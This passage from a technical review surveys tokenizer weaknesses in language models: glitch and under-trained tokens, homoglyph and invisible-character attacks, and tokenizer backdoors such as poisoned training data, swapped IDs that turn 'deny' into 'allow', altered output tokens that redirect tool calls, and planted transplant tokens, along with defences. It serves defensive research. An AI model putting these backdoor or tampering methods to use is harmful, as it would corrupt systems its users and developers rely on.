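All 24 models had such tokens. The test typically confirmed 5% to 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The extremes were 6 of 1,280 candidates for AI21's Jamba and 2,450 of 2,966 for Qwen1.5 32B, whose developers had extended an OpenAI vocabulary with their own tokens.

Land and Bartolo compared their indicators with token counts shared by OLMo's developers. The indicators closely tracked those counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the top 2% had found 175 (the paper's main table gives 178), so this shortcut misses few failing tokens.

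The repetition test measures whether a model can produce a token, which isn't quite the same as whether it can read one. For example, Jamba's start-of-text marker clearly occurred in training, but the model only ever reads it, and gave it a probability of about one in 100 million as output. A token can also pass the test and still cause errors in ordinary use.

Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking them to copy a list of suspicious strings into reformatted code. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Some suspicious strings from Claude 2's vocabulary caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different vocabulary. A new vocabulary can also bring new under-trained tokens, as GPT-4o's did.

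### Searching by cluster or by uncertainty

Li and colleagues define a glitch token more broadly, as one that the model fails to repeat, to spell with hyphens or to give the length of. They found 7,895 such tokens across seven models and sorted them into five types: joined words, meaningless strings of letters, strings of symbols, mixtures of letters and symbols, and strings with characters outside basic English text. Strings of symbols were the most common type in GPT-4 (48%), and strings with characters outside basic English text were the most common in Llama 2 7B (46%).

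They also noticed that these tokens lie close together in the embedding space. Their program, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting graph into clusters. It tests a small sample from each cluster, keeps the clusters in which a token failed, and repeats the process until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking.

On eight open models, GlitchHunter found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (its recall), and 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (its precision). It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, while testing every token took about four to eleven hours. The recall figure is a little doubtful because Li and colleagues report only 39% recall for a baseline that tests a random half of the vocabulary, which should contain about half of the glitch tokens.

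Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σ P(v | t) × log P(v | t),

where P(v | t) is the probability that the next token is v. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and about 1.39 if it is torn equally between four tokens. From a starting token, the program uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest neighbours. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one whose true entropy is highest. Staying among near neighbours keeps the estimates fairly accurate. However, a model that confidently repeats the wrong string has low entropy, so the search could pass over some glitch tokens.

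Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612.0 glitch tokens among its first 1,000 candidates, compared with 553.9 for Land and Bartolo's method and 40.9 for GlitchHunter. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, GlitchMiner found 568, while Land and Bartolo's method found 664. Wu and colleagues don't report recall, so it's unclear how many glitch tokens all three methods missed.

GlitchHunter therefore looks almost perfect in one paper and poor in the other. One reason is that the papers count different things, as the results for Llama 2 7B show.

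| Study | A token counts if the model | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | gives it less than 1% probability in all three prompts | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | fails to repeat it in all three prompts | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length | roughly 1,800 to 2,300 |

The last row is an estimate from the paper's results for GlitchHunter and for random sampling. The studies also differ in that the first used the base model while the others used the chat version, and only the last estimate covers the whole vocabulary. Most of the gap still probably comes from their different definitions. Li and colleagues' examples include "wurden", which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". It is a common German verb form, so it is unlikely to be under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense.

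### Tokens that contain part of a character

Byte-level BPE merges bytes without regard to character boundaries. The Japanese character "ミ", for example, consists of the bytes E3, 83 and 9F. One token may end with E3 83 and another may begin with 9F, and neither token is readable text by itself. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls these incomplete tokens and counts 1,224 of them in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000.

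An incomplete token can only appear next to tokens that supply its missing bytes. Its stray bytes can belong to many unrelated characters, so the model needs the neighbouring token to tell them apart. Jang and colleagues suspected that a model would fail when an incomplete token had an unfamiliar neighbour, even if both tokens were well trained.

They tested this with "improbable bigrams", pairs of incomplete tokens that together form valid text in two different scripts. Such a combination probably never occurred in training. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, according to Land and Bartolo's indicators, and checked that typing the text produces the two tokens. They counted a model as failing on a phrase only if it couldn't repeat the phrase in response to any of four prompts.

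One control replaced each incomplete token with a complete token that had received about as much training. The other kept the phrase but split it at character boundaries, so the model received no incomplete tokens of this kind.

| Model | Improbable bigrams | Complete tokens | Same phrases, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
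| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The second control is more convincing because it uses identical text, whereas complete tokens usually come from more familiar text. The tokenizer would never produce these alternative splits, and they are longer, so they should be harder to repeat. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo still repeated nearly every phrase.

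EXAONE still failed on half of the phrases, so much of its difficulty must come from something other than the incomplete tokens, perhaps the odd mixture of scripts. Command R did no better. Jang and colleagues suggest its very large vocabulary might matter but couldn't establish the cause.

These failures differ from those of ordinary under-trained tokens because each token may be common and only the pair is new. Land and Bartolo's procedure would miss them because it tests one token at a time and excludes incomplete tokens. Developers can avoid the problem by preventing merges across character boundaries when they build the vocabulary.

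### Output that is not valid text

Incomplete tokens also affect what a model can write. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, prove that a model whose vocabulary contains any token that is invalid UTF-8 can produce output that is invalid UTF-8. Write V for the set of tokens, V* for all sequences of them and U for all valid texts. Then

if V ⊄ U, then V* ⊄ U.

The proof is short because a sequence may consist of the invalid token alone. The result also covers byte fallback, because half of the 256 byte values aren't valid characters by themselves. According to *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, a conference version of the work, a vocabulary smaller than Unicode must either leave out some characters or allow invalid output.

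The theorem doesn't show how often models produce invalid output. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) studies when byte-level models learn to write valid UTF-8 during training. It distinguishes invalid bytes from valid text with the wrong content. Software that restricts the model's next token can rule out the invalid bytes but can't correct the content.

A program can garble even valid output if it decodes one token at a time. The letter "é" is two bytes, C3 and A9. If they arrive in separate tokens, such a program shows two replacement symbols instead of one letter. Firestone and colleagues found that this fault had occurred in several popular inference servers.

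They also found it in SynCode, their own tool for making a model's output follow a grammar. They gave a model 100 tweets and asked it to respond to each with one emoji. The old version of SynCode, which worked with characters, crashed every time, so accuracy was 0%. With a new version that works with bytes, there were no crashes and accuracy was 62%. A tester using only the old version could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

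### Could such tokens lower a benchmark score?

In principle, a single under-trained token can make a model appear to lack knowledge it has. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about a small game studio and got a sensible answer. When they deleted the space before the studio's name, the tokenizer combined the name with the preceding word into one under-trained token, and the model gave an answer about curry. A benchmark would score that answer as a gap in knowledge.

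Li and colleagues also counted glitch tokens in three large collections of instructions and conversations. Averaged over seven models, glitch tokens made up 2.1% to 3.4% of the text. These figures use the broad definition. Tokens this common in everyday conversations are unlikely to have been nearly absent from training. Most are probably tokens that appeared often in training but that the model can't spell or measure correctly.

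None of these studies counts under-trained tokens in GLUE, SNLI or SQuAD. Land and Bartolo's 24 models all use BPE, so their results don't give a figure for BERT. By Land and Bartolo's strict definition, under-trained tokens should be very rare in SNLI's plain descriptions of photographs. SQuAD's passages contain more unusual names, so they may contain a few more of these tokens. An attack that searches the whole vocabulary for harmful replacements could pick under-trained tokens, and its success rate would then partly measure gaps in training.

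File formats can also introduce untrained tokens. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear untrained. Windows line endings include a carriage return, so a tester who saved the same questions in that format would send GPT-2 an apparently untrained token on every line.

Byte-level BPE can represent any text only if its vocabulary contains all the bytes that text can use. *TokEval* (2026) includes three byte-level tokenizers whose vocabularies lack 32 of the 256 bytes, because those bytes didn't occur in the text used to build the vocabularies. The tokenizers silently delete the missing bytes, so the evaluation never scores the models on them. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one byte and replaces it with the token that marks the end of a document.

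To find out whether under-trained tokens affect a benchmark, a tester could use Land and Bartolo's published tool to list a model's suspicious tokens, then search the tokenized questions for them. If the model gets a question containing one of these tokens wrong, the tester could split the token into smaller pieces and ask again, as Jang and colleagues did with their phrases. A correct answer on the second attempt would suggest that the token caused the error.

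The published counts of under-trained tokens come from models released in 2024 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones. Firestone and colleagues list Qwen3 and Phi-4 as byte-level and Gemma 3 as using byte fallback, so all three can produce invalid UTF-8. The number of under-trained tokens in each model depends instead on how well the vocabulary matches the model's training text.

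## Can a vocabulary carry a backdoor?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger, such as a particular word or character, sets off. Without the trigger the system works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can build one around a tokenizer if they have access to the training data, the tokenizer's files, or a model whose tokens a developer will later copy into another model. An attacker with access to the tokenizer's files can do this without changing any of the model's weights.

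### Poisoned training data

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Shaofeng Li and colleagues used homoglyphs as triggers. They replaced a few neighbouring characters with homoglyphs in each of a small share of the training examples and gave these examples the answer the attacker wanted. They then fine-tuned a model on both the altered and normal examples.

The tokenizer turns many of the altered words into [UNK]. This token is rare in ordinary English text, so BERT can easily learn to associate it with the attacker's answer. The success rate here is the share of all inputs with the trigger that produce this answer.

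| Task | Attacker's aim | Poisoned share of the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments (BERT) | pass a toxic comment as harmless | 0.3% (87 comments) | 97.91% |
| English–French translation | add a fixed sentence to the translation | 0.05% (about 20,000 sentence pairs) | nearly 100% |
| SQuAD (BERT) | return a fixed sentence as the answer | 0.03% (27 questions) | over 90% |

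The poisoned models did about as well as normal ones on clean text. On SQuAD, exact match stayed at about 80%.

The backdoor sometimes depended on more than whether the text contained an unknown token. With 3% of the comments poisoned, one homoglyph at the start of a comment succeeded 83.70% of the time and four succeeded 99.45% of the time. If every homoglyph produced [UNK], one should work about as well as four, so BERT's vocabulary probably contains some of them. In translation, the position also mattered. A model that had learned the trigger at the start of sentences responded to it 99.8% of the time there, but only 5.7% of the time at the end.

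Li and colleagues assume that the attacker posts text on websites and that the victim collects it. This is realistic for translation, where a website can supply both the sentence and its translation. It is less realistic for toxic comments, because the attacker also needs the comments to have the wrong label. If the victim hires people to label them, those people will read the homoglyphs as ordinary letters and mark a toxic comment as toxic. Another limitation of the SQuAD attack is that the passage must also contain the attacker's sentence.

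### Words that receive another word's ID

In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) edited the vocabulary without changing the training data or the weights. Their simpler attack swaps the IDs of two words. The IDs below are invented.

| Word | Original ID | New ID | Embedding that the model now looks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 11 | 27 | the one it learned for "awful" |
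| awful | 27 | 11 | the one it learned for "good" |

The embedding table is the same as before, but the tokenizer now sends "good" to the wrong row. Write t for the original tokenizer, t′ for the altered one and f for the model. The output can change only on a text x for which

t′(x) ≠ t(x).

On all other text, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same result. A test set that contains neither word would therefore give the same score before and after the attack.

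The second attack changes how the tokenizer splits a trigger word, so that an extra word appears beside it. For example, a negative word might appear before every mention of a particular politician's name.

Huang and colleagues tested both attacks on models that use WordPiece, BPE or Unigram, a third subword method. The table gives the results for exchanged words.

| Task | Success rate | Change on clean text |
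|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2 and SemEval 2014) | 78% to 87% | AUC falls by 0.3 to 1.2 points |
| Named entity recognition | 100% | F1 falls by 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| English–German translation | 100% | none on text without the trigger |

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples of one class above those of another. The small losses on sentiment probably occur because an exchange works in both directions, so a clean review that contains "awful" is misread too. Adding words did more damage, lowering AUC by 0.5 to 4.5 points.

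The 100% rates are less impressive than they look, because if the attacker wants a system to miss a company's name and the tokenizer replaces that name with another word, the model never receives the name. Sentiment is harder to control because a review usually contains other clues. Every SST-2 success rate is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that only 32 sentences in the test contained a trigger.

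### Remapped entries and altered output

NVIDIA's security testers give "deny" the ID of "allow" in *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*. An instruction to deny all unauthorised users then reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. The two words now share one ID and no word has the old ID of "deny", whereas swapping the IDs would leave each word with its own.

The same edit can corrupt the output. For example, the tokenizer can print "allow" after the model has correctly chosen the token for "deny". In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) applied this to models that operate other software. Changing one token's text was enough to redirect web addresses, replace a command, or add a second tool call to each one the model made. The attack worked with three common model file formats, and it survives fine-tuning because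 fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary.

The chat template, which usually comes with the tokenizer, can also carry a backdoor, as *BadTemplate* (2026) and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describe.

### Damaged merge lists

Removing one merge from a BPE tokenizer's list can make later tokens unreachable. In the toy corpus, BPE forms "est" from "es" and "t", so without the merge that creates "es", the tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low", "e", "s", "t".

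In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) measured how much a trained model depends on its tokenizer's merge list. They damaged the merge list of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and left the weights unchanged. They used three tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Higher scores are better on all three.

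| How the tokenizer splits the prompt | MMLU | German–English translation | Open-ended text (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.904 |
| With the merges in random order | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.245 |
| Into single characters | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.399 |
| With 149,802 merges deleted | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.170 |

Shuffling a tokenizer's merges lowers MMLU scores by only about four points but ruins open-ended writing. Sawada and Goyal suggest that multiple-choice answers are too short to show the damage. A tester who checked a downloaded model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss a badly corrupted tokenizer, or attribute a slightly low score to the model itself.

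Deleting about 107,000 or 116,000 merges made little difference. The model may rely mostly on a core of well-trained tokens and hardly use much of the remaining vocabulary. Two tokenization methods that ignore the merge list also worked nearly as well as the standard one. One repeatedly takes the longest match, and the other finds the split with the fewest tokens. A service that used either method would not depend on the merge list, but someone could still tamper with its vocabulary.

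This damage is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because it affects nearly all text and has no trigger. An attacker might be able to move or delete a few merges so that only a chosen word breaks into fragments, but Sawada and Goyal did not test that, and all their results come from one model.

Damaged merges can also cost money. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, researchers at the security company TrendAI altered the merges of several small models and got about 2.09 times as many tokens for the same text. A window of 4,000 tokens then held about 5,900 characters of English, down from 12,500. Customers who pay by the token would pay about twice as much for the same input.

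### A token that becomes active in another model

Developers sometimes combine a base model with a donor model that has a different vocabulary. Any token that exists only in the donor then needs an embedding in the base. Copying the donor's embedding wouldn't work, because the two models represent meaning differently.

Transplant tools use the tokens that both models share. They express the donor's embedding as a weighted sum of shared tokens' embeddings and apply the same weights in the base:

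e_donor(new) ≈ Σ βⱼ × e_donor(j), then e_base(new) = Σ βⱼ × e_base(j),

where j runs over the chosen shared tokens and βⱼ is the weight of each. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, show that the same weights can give a harmless embedding in one model and a harmful one in the other. A toy case with two shared tokens, each with a weight of 1, shows how.

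| Model | First shared token | Second shared token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (1, 0) | (−1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Base | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

In the donor, the two embeddings almost cancel out, so the model hardly ever produces the new token. In the base, they reinforce each other, and if their sum points in a direction common among the base's internal vectors, the base produces the token constantly. The transplant itself triggers the backdoor, so ordinary prompts are then enough to elicit the token.

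Liu and colleagues first tested all 20 pairings of five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. In 10 pairings, the planted token appeared in at least half of the base's answers on at least one of three prompt sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. They then extended the tests to 65 pairings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also tested one Gemma-2-2B donor with 13 bases. The token appeared in more than 99% of answers from eight of those bases, but each base needed its own version.

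The effect depends on the pairing. One base model only repeated the token. In another, the token appeared in 65.8% of answers but made up only 9.4% of the text, which stayed readable. An attacker could use this to insert an insult or a hidden label.

The attacker can only add a token to the donor, and has to know which base model the victim will use and how the transplant tool works. The victim must also accept new tokens without checking them, which is the default in mergekit, a popular tool for combining models. Fine-tuning the combined model afterwards helped mainly on prompts that resembled the training text. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to continue passages from Wikipedia, the token still appeared more than 87% of the time.

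### How realistic is each kind of access?

All of these attacks are research demonstrations. Tampering with files seems the easiest, since a tokenizer is often a plain text file and anyone can publish an altered copy of an open model. The attacker then has to persuade people to download that copy instead of the original.

NVIDIA points out that changing the file on a victim's own computer requires write access to the stored copy or to the process that builds the software. An attacker with that access could usually do other harm, so the main attraction of editing the tokenizer is that few people would look there. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, HiddenLayer confirmed that no public scanner checked for such edits at the time.

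An attacker can poison training data without access to the victim's systems, but must control the answers as well as the text. The transplant attack has the fewest potential victims, because relatively few developers move tokens between models, and those who do would have to choose the attacker's donor model.

### Which checks would catch them?

A file hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A reference comparison checks each vocabulary entry and merge against the original developer's tokenizer. A round-trip test turns text into tokens and back, then compares the result with the original text.

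| Attack | File hash | Reference comparison | Round-trip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | no | no | finds words that became [UNK], if run on the training data |
| Two words exchange IDs | yes | yes | no |
| Two words share an ID | yes | yes | yes, if it covers both words |
| Altered merge list | yes | yes | no |
| Token planted in a donor | yes | yes | no |

The round-trip test, which encodes text and then decodes it, misses a swap of two words' IDs because the tokenizer uses the same altered list in both directions. It turns "good" into 27 and 27 back into "good", so the text comes back unchanged. But if "deny" and "allow" share an ID, that ID can decode to only one of them, so the other word fails the test.

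A hash can reveal tampering only if it comes from someone trustworthy. If the attacker published the model, the hash on the same page will match the altered file. For a modified copy of a well-known model, comparing the tokenizer with the original avoids this problem, because the two should normally match apart from any documented additions. The comparison also takes far less computation than running the model on huge numbers of inputs to look for triggers, a defence that Huang and colleagues consider resource-intensive and not guaranteed to succeed.

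Running both tokenizers on sample sentences is a weaker check than comparing the files, because the samples may not contain the trigger. TrendAI suggests recording the usual number of tokens per character and raising an alarm if it shifts by 10% to 15%. That would catch a merge list that doubles the token count, but it would miss an exchange of two words, which leaves the count unchanged.

A donor model may have no trusted original to compare it with, since adding new tokens can be a legitimate reason to publish a model. Liu and colleagues found that Magikarp, Land and Bartolo's scanner for under-trained tokens, missed the planted token in all 20 of their first pairings. They suggest withholding new embeddings or testing them before use. For instance, a developer could give the combined model a few hundred ordinary prompts and count how often each new token appears in its output.

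To find poisoned data, the developer has to examine the training examples, for instance by counting [UNK] tokens and checking whether they occur mostly with one label. Li and colleagues concede that a spelling checker would also remove their homoglyphs, though it could delete legitimate symbols too, such as mathematical ones in formulas.

If an attack gets past these checks, ordinary logs may not explain it. A text-only log would correctly show that the user wrote "deny" but would omit the token IDs the model received, so NVIDIA advises developers to record those as well.

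## Do byte-level models and varied tokenization remove the problem?

Neither approach removes the problem entirely. Byte-level BPE can represent every character, but a foreign letter still breaks a common token into several rare ones. Splitting text in varied ways during training exposes the model to more of these fragments, and a model that processes single bytes has no larger tokens that could be broken up. Both approaches have drawbacks, and neither stops a user from typing a control token.

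### Invisible characters in large models

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how much invisible characters reduce models' performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They inserted one to three variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol, after every character. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens.

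| Model | No insertions | One per character | Three per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |

The insertions both split words and add noise. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues also split the original problems into single characters without inserting anything. Qwen3-30B without reasoning then scored 91.4%, compared with 94.1% normally and 43.4% with one insertion per character. So splitting alone accounts for about 3 of the 51 points lost. Splitting lowers the scores of small models much more. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

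Inserting a visible letter "A" after each character lowered accuracy to 3.2%, far more damage than one invisible character did. The tokenizer had merged many of the As with their neighbours into unrelated tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced it to keep every character separate, the extra damage disappeared. A familiar but wrong token can therefore mislead a model more than fragments do, as when Charmer turned "charming" into "harming".

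Unlike [UNK], these fragments still contain the original text, and prompting can help a model use it. An instruction to remove the odd characters raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. The test is also extreme, since it at least doubles the length of the text, and a clean-up step that deletes variation selectors would defeat it.

### Look-alike characters in large models

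Homoglyphs are harder to delete because each one replaces a character that the reader needs. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested them on ChatGPT and Gemini using 69 discrete mathematics homework questions. They wanted questions that students could read but chatbots would get wrong.

Replacing characters with look-alikes was often not enough to mislead the models. They had learned many of the questions from textbooks and restored the original wording, even when whole words were missing. Alexander and colleagues therefore changed a detail of the question where necessary, and wrote the new detail with a look-alike that the models didn't recognise. In a well-known puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the "8" with a look-alike of "6". A person reads "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the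 original 8-gallon version.

They report that they could make both models fail on every question.

| Model | Average attempts per question | Most attempts | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 5 | 3.09 |
| Gemini | 1.67 | 12 | 3.01 |

These numbers don't show how much the look-alikes contributed, because the paper gives no scores for control questions, such as the jug puzzle with an ordinary "6". The minimum number of changed characters was zero, so at least one failure needed no look-alike. Some failures are also debatable. In one, ChatGPT overlooked a disguised "7" and proved that xy, rather than 7xy, is irrational. The statement is true either way, and the proof needs only a small change.

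Replacing more characters with look-alikes sometimes did less damage. When all four copies of a digit in a sum were replaced with the same look-alike, ChatGPT treated it as π and solved the sum correctly in those terms. When only one copy was replaced, ChatGPT treated the look-alike as the digit in the textbook version of the problem and solved the wrong problem.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, an earlier study of GPT models, shows a different difficulty in interpreting such results. The models had to judge whether each of 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises matched its description. The right answer was always "Yes", and every model answered correctly when the code was unaltered. The table shows the share of correct answers when the researchers altered the first 20% of the code or all of it. For homoglyphs, the percentage of code altered counts only characters that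 have an exact look-alike.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 (June 2023), 20% altered | GPT-3.5 (June 2023), all altered | GPT-4o, best result at any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 86.7% | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| Invisible characters | 65.7% | 47.7% | 2.0% |
| Reorderings | 72.7% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| Deletions | 60.3% | 15.3% | 1.3% |

GPT-4o looks far worse than its predecessor, possibly only because it answered "No" whenever it noticed strange characters. The researchers suspect such a safeguard. Every code sample in the test matched its description, so a "No" could reflect either caution or misreading. "No" is also a defensible answer, since heavily altered code would probably not run. All three models in the study are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

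### One string, many token sequences

A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a string into tokens, but the tokenizer always produces the same one. The toy BPE vocabulary has ten letters and the tokens "es", "est", "lo" and "low". We can count the ways to build "lowest" by working from left to right. At each letter, we take every token that could end there and add up the number of ways to build the text before it.

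| Text so far | Possible last token | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| l | l | 1 |
| lo | o, lo | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| low | w, low | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| lowe | e | 3 |
| lowes | s, es | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| lowest | t, est | 6 + 3 = 9 |

A model trained in the usual way would only ever receive one of the nine possible token sequences for "lowest", which is "low", "est". The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Ten such words in a row have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

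Only an attacker who can submit token IDs can choose among these sequences. But the unusual ones also matter indirectly, because a typo or a foreign letter often stops the tokenizer from merging pieces it would otherwise merge.

### Training on varied splits

Subword regularisation, which Taku Kudo introduced for translation models in 2018, trains a model on several different splits of the same text. BPE-dropout, from 2020, does this by skipping merges at random during training. If it skips the merge of "e" and "s" in "lowest", the tokenizer can't form "est", and the result is "low", "e", "s", "t". If it skips the merge of "lo" and "w", the result is "lo", "w", "est". After training, the tokenizer applies all its merges.

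Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, point out that BPE-dropout's skipping rate gives poor control over how much the text changes. For one sentence and Llama 3's tokenizer, a rate of 10% added 0.75 splits on average, while 50% added between 6 and 44. The method also produces some splits much more often than others.

They compared three other ways to vary the splits:

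- **StochasTok**, an existing method, repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller tokens. It can't reach every split. If "re", "vol" and "ution" are tokens but "revol" and "volution" are not, it can never divide "revolution" into those three pieces.
- **StochasTok-Uni** decides how many splits each token gets, then chooses evenly among all the ways to make them.
- **Uniform-K** chooses evenly among all token sequences at a set distance from the normal one, including sequences whose tokens cross the normal boundaries.

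In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Language Game, a set of multiple-choice spelling questions, such as which of four words contains the most "b"s. They then tested it on normal splits, random splits and splits chosen by an attacker. The attacker started from the normal split, tried similar ones, kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer, and repeated the process.

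| Splits used in fine-tuning | Normal splits | Random splits | Attacker's splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% to 96.2% | 89.0% to 97.6% | 69.6% |

The ranges cover three settings for the number of splits. Varied splits removed most of the weakness without lowering accuracy on normal text, but the attacker still caused errors on about a quarter of the questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

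Language Game probably exaggerates the problem, because its questions are about the letters inside words. Without fine-tuning, a Llama model with eight billion parameters lost about 14 points on Language Game when the questions were split into tokens at random, but only 2 to 7 points on six tests of general knowledge and common sense. Adding five worked examples with varied splits to the prompt also helped this larger model, raising its accuracy on Language Game under attack from 18.8% to about 50%.

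The drawbacks of training on varied splits depend on when it happens. Fine-tuning on them requires extra training examples but doesn't slow the finished model. Pre-training on them has larger drawbacks. In a small model with 50 million parameters, replacing ordinary pre-training with StochasTok pre-training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.77 to 53.06 on normally split text. On randomly split text, it lowered perplexity from 474.72 to 30.28. The model had to learn many ways to split each word, and it became worse at predicting the usual split.

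Steger and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified model with one layer. If at most k tokens change, its output changes by at most

C × √k,

where C depends on the model's weights. The bound doesn't show that varied splits make C smaller. The evidence for that is a separate measurement, in which different splits of a word had more similar internal vectors after varied fine-tuning.

It is much less certain that this training protects against misspelled text. After pre-training with StochasTok, the small model's score on questions with keyboard errors rose from 29.3% to 41.5%, but that is a change from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 41. On questions with contractions, the score fell from 58.5% to 41.5%. The main attacks change only how text is split into tokens, not its letters.

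### Models that read bytes or characters

A model can also do without subwords. ByT5, from 2021, reads text byte by byte. CANINE, from the same year, reads characters and then shortens the sequence inside the model to save computation. For a byte model, "lowest" is six tokens. Replacing the "o" with a Cyrillic "о" makes it seven, five of them unchanged. A typo can't change how the rest of the word is split, and each text has only one possible byte sequence.

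Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, which allows a fairer comparison than testing ByT5 against BERT. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports the models' scores on ordinary English benchmarks, where reading bytes did not consistently help or hurt. On a test of analogies, the model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer scored 78.2%, the one with GPT-2's tokenizer 76.7%, and the one with BERT's 36.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the same three models scored 20.9%, 24.3% and 20.2%.

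Reading small units also does not make a model robust by itself. Of the classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues attacked, the character-only model did worst. It was a small network from 2019, and a large byte model might do much better, but that advantage would have to come from training.

### Converting a large model to bytes

Training a large byte model from scratch is expensive, so Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted an existing one, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters:

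1. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the 256 byte tokens with their embeddings, 35 special tokens and 93 placeholders. They left the rest of the network unchanged.
2. They trained the model on dictionary entries and conversations that the original model had written, so that it learned which bytes form which characters.
3. They continued with a mixture that consisted mostly of Wikipedia text.

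The training took about 1,430 GPU hours. The table compares the two models with reasoning mode off. CUTE is a set of English tasks such as deleting or replacing letters.

| Test | Original | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
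| Letter tasks (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Choosing a Chinese character with the same sound | 96.5% | 57.5% |

Reasoning removes most of the byte model's advantage on letter tasks. With it, the original model scores 89.4% on CUTE and the byte model 91.2%, because the original can spell words out before it answers. The byte model's lost knowledge about Chinese characters is harder to recover. With reasoning, it scored 34% on questions about the number of strokes in a character, while the original scored 69%. These tests measure skill with letters, so they don't show whether typos or look-alike characters mislead the byte model less.

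The byte model's largest drawback is its speed. Each step takes about as long as in the original model but produces only one byte. On the same hardware, the byte model wrote 7.7 Chinese characters or 24.3 English characters a second, while the original wrote 33.1 and 115.4. Given a Chinese input of 64 kilobytes, the byte model took 29.6 seconds to begin its answer, compared with 4.5 for the original.

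The byte model also produced sound writing of its own in only 11 of the 22 languages tested, compared with 21 for the original, though it could still copy a sentence in all 22. Greek, Korean and Thai were among those that degraded. The extra training used only Chinese and English, so Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the data rather than the byte format. The test had only three items per language.

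Some failures come from writing one byte at a time. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, an earlier pilot version reached the output limit without answering 34 of 198 items from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The original model never did this. About half of these outputs repeated the same bytes, and in the rest the model kept reconsidering the problem. Random sampling reduced the number of unanswered items to 24. A tester who marked all 34 as wrong would have mistaken a failure to stop for a lack of knowledge.

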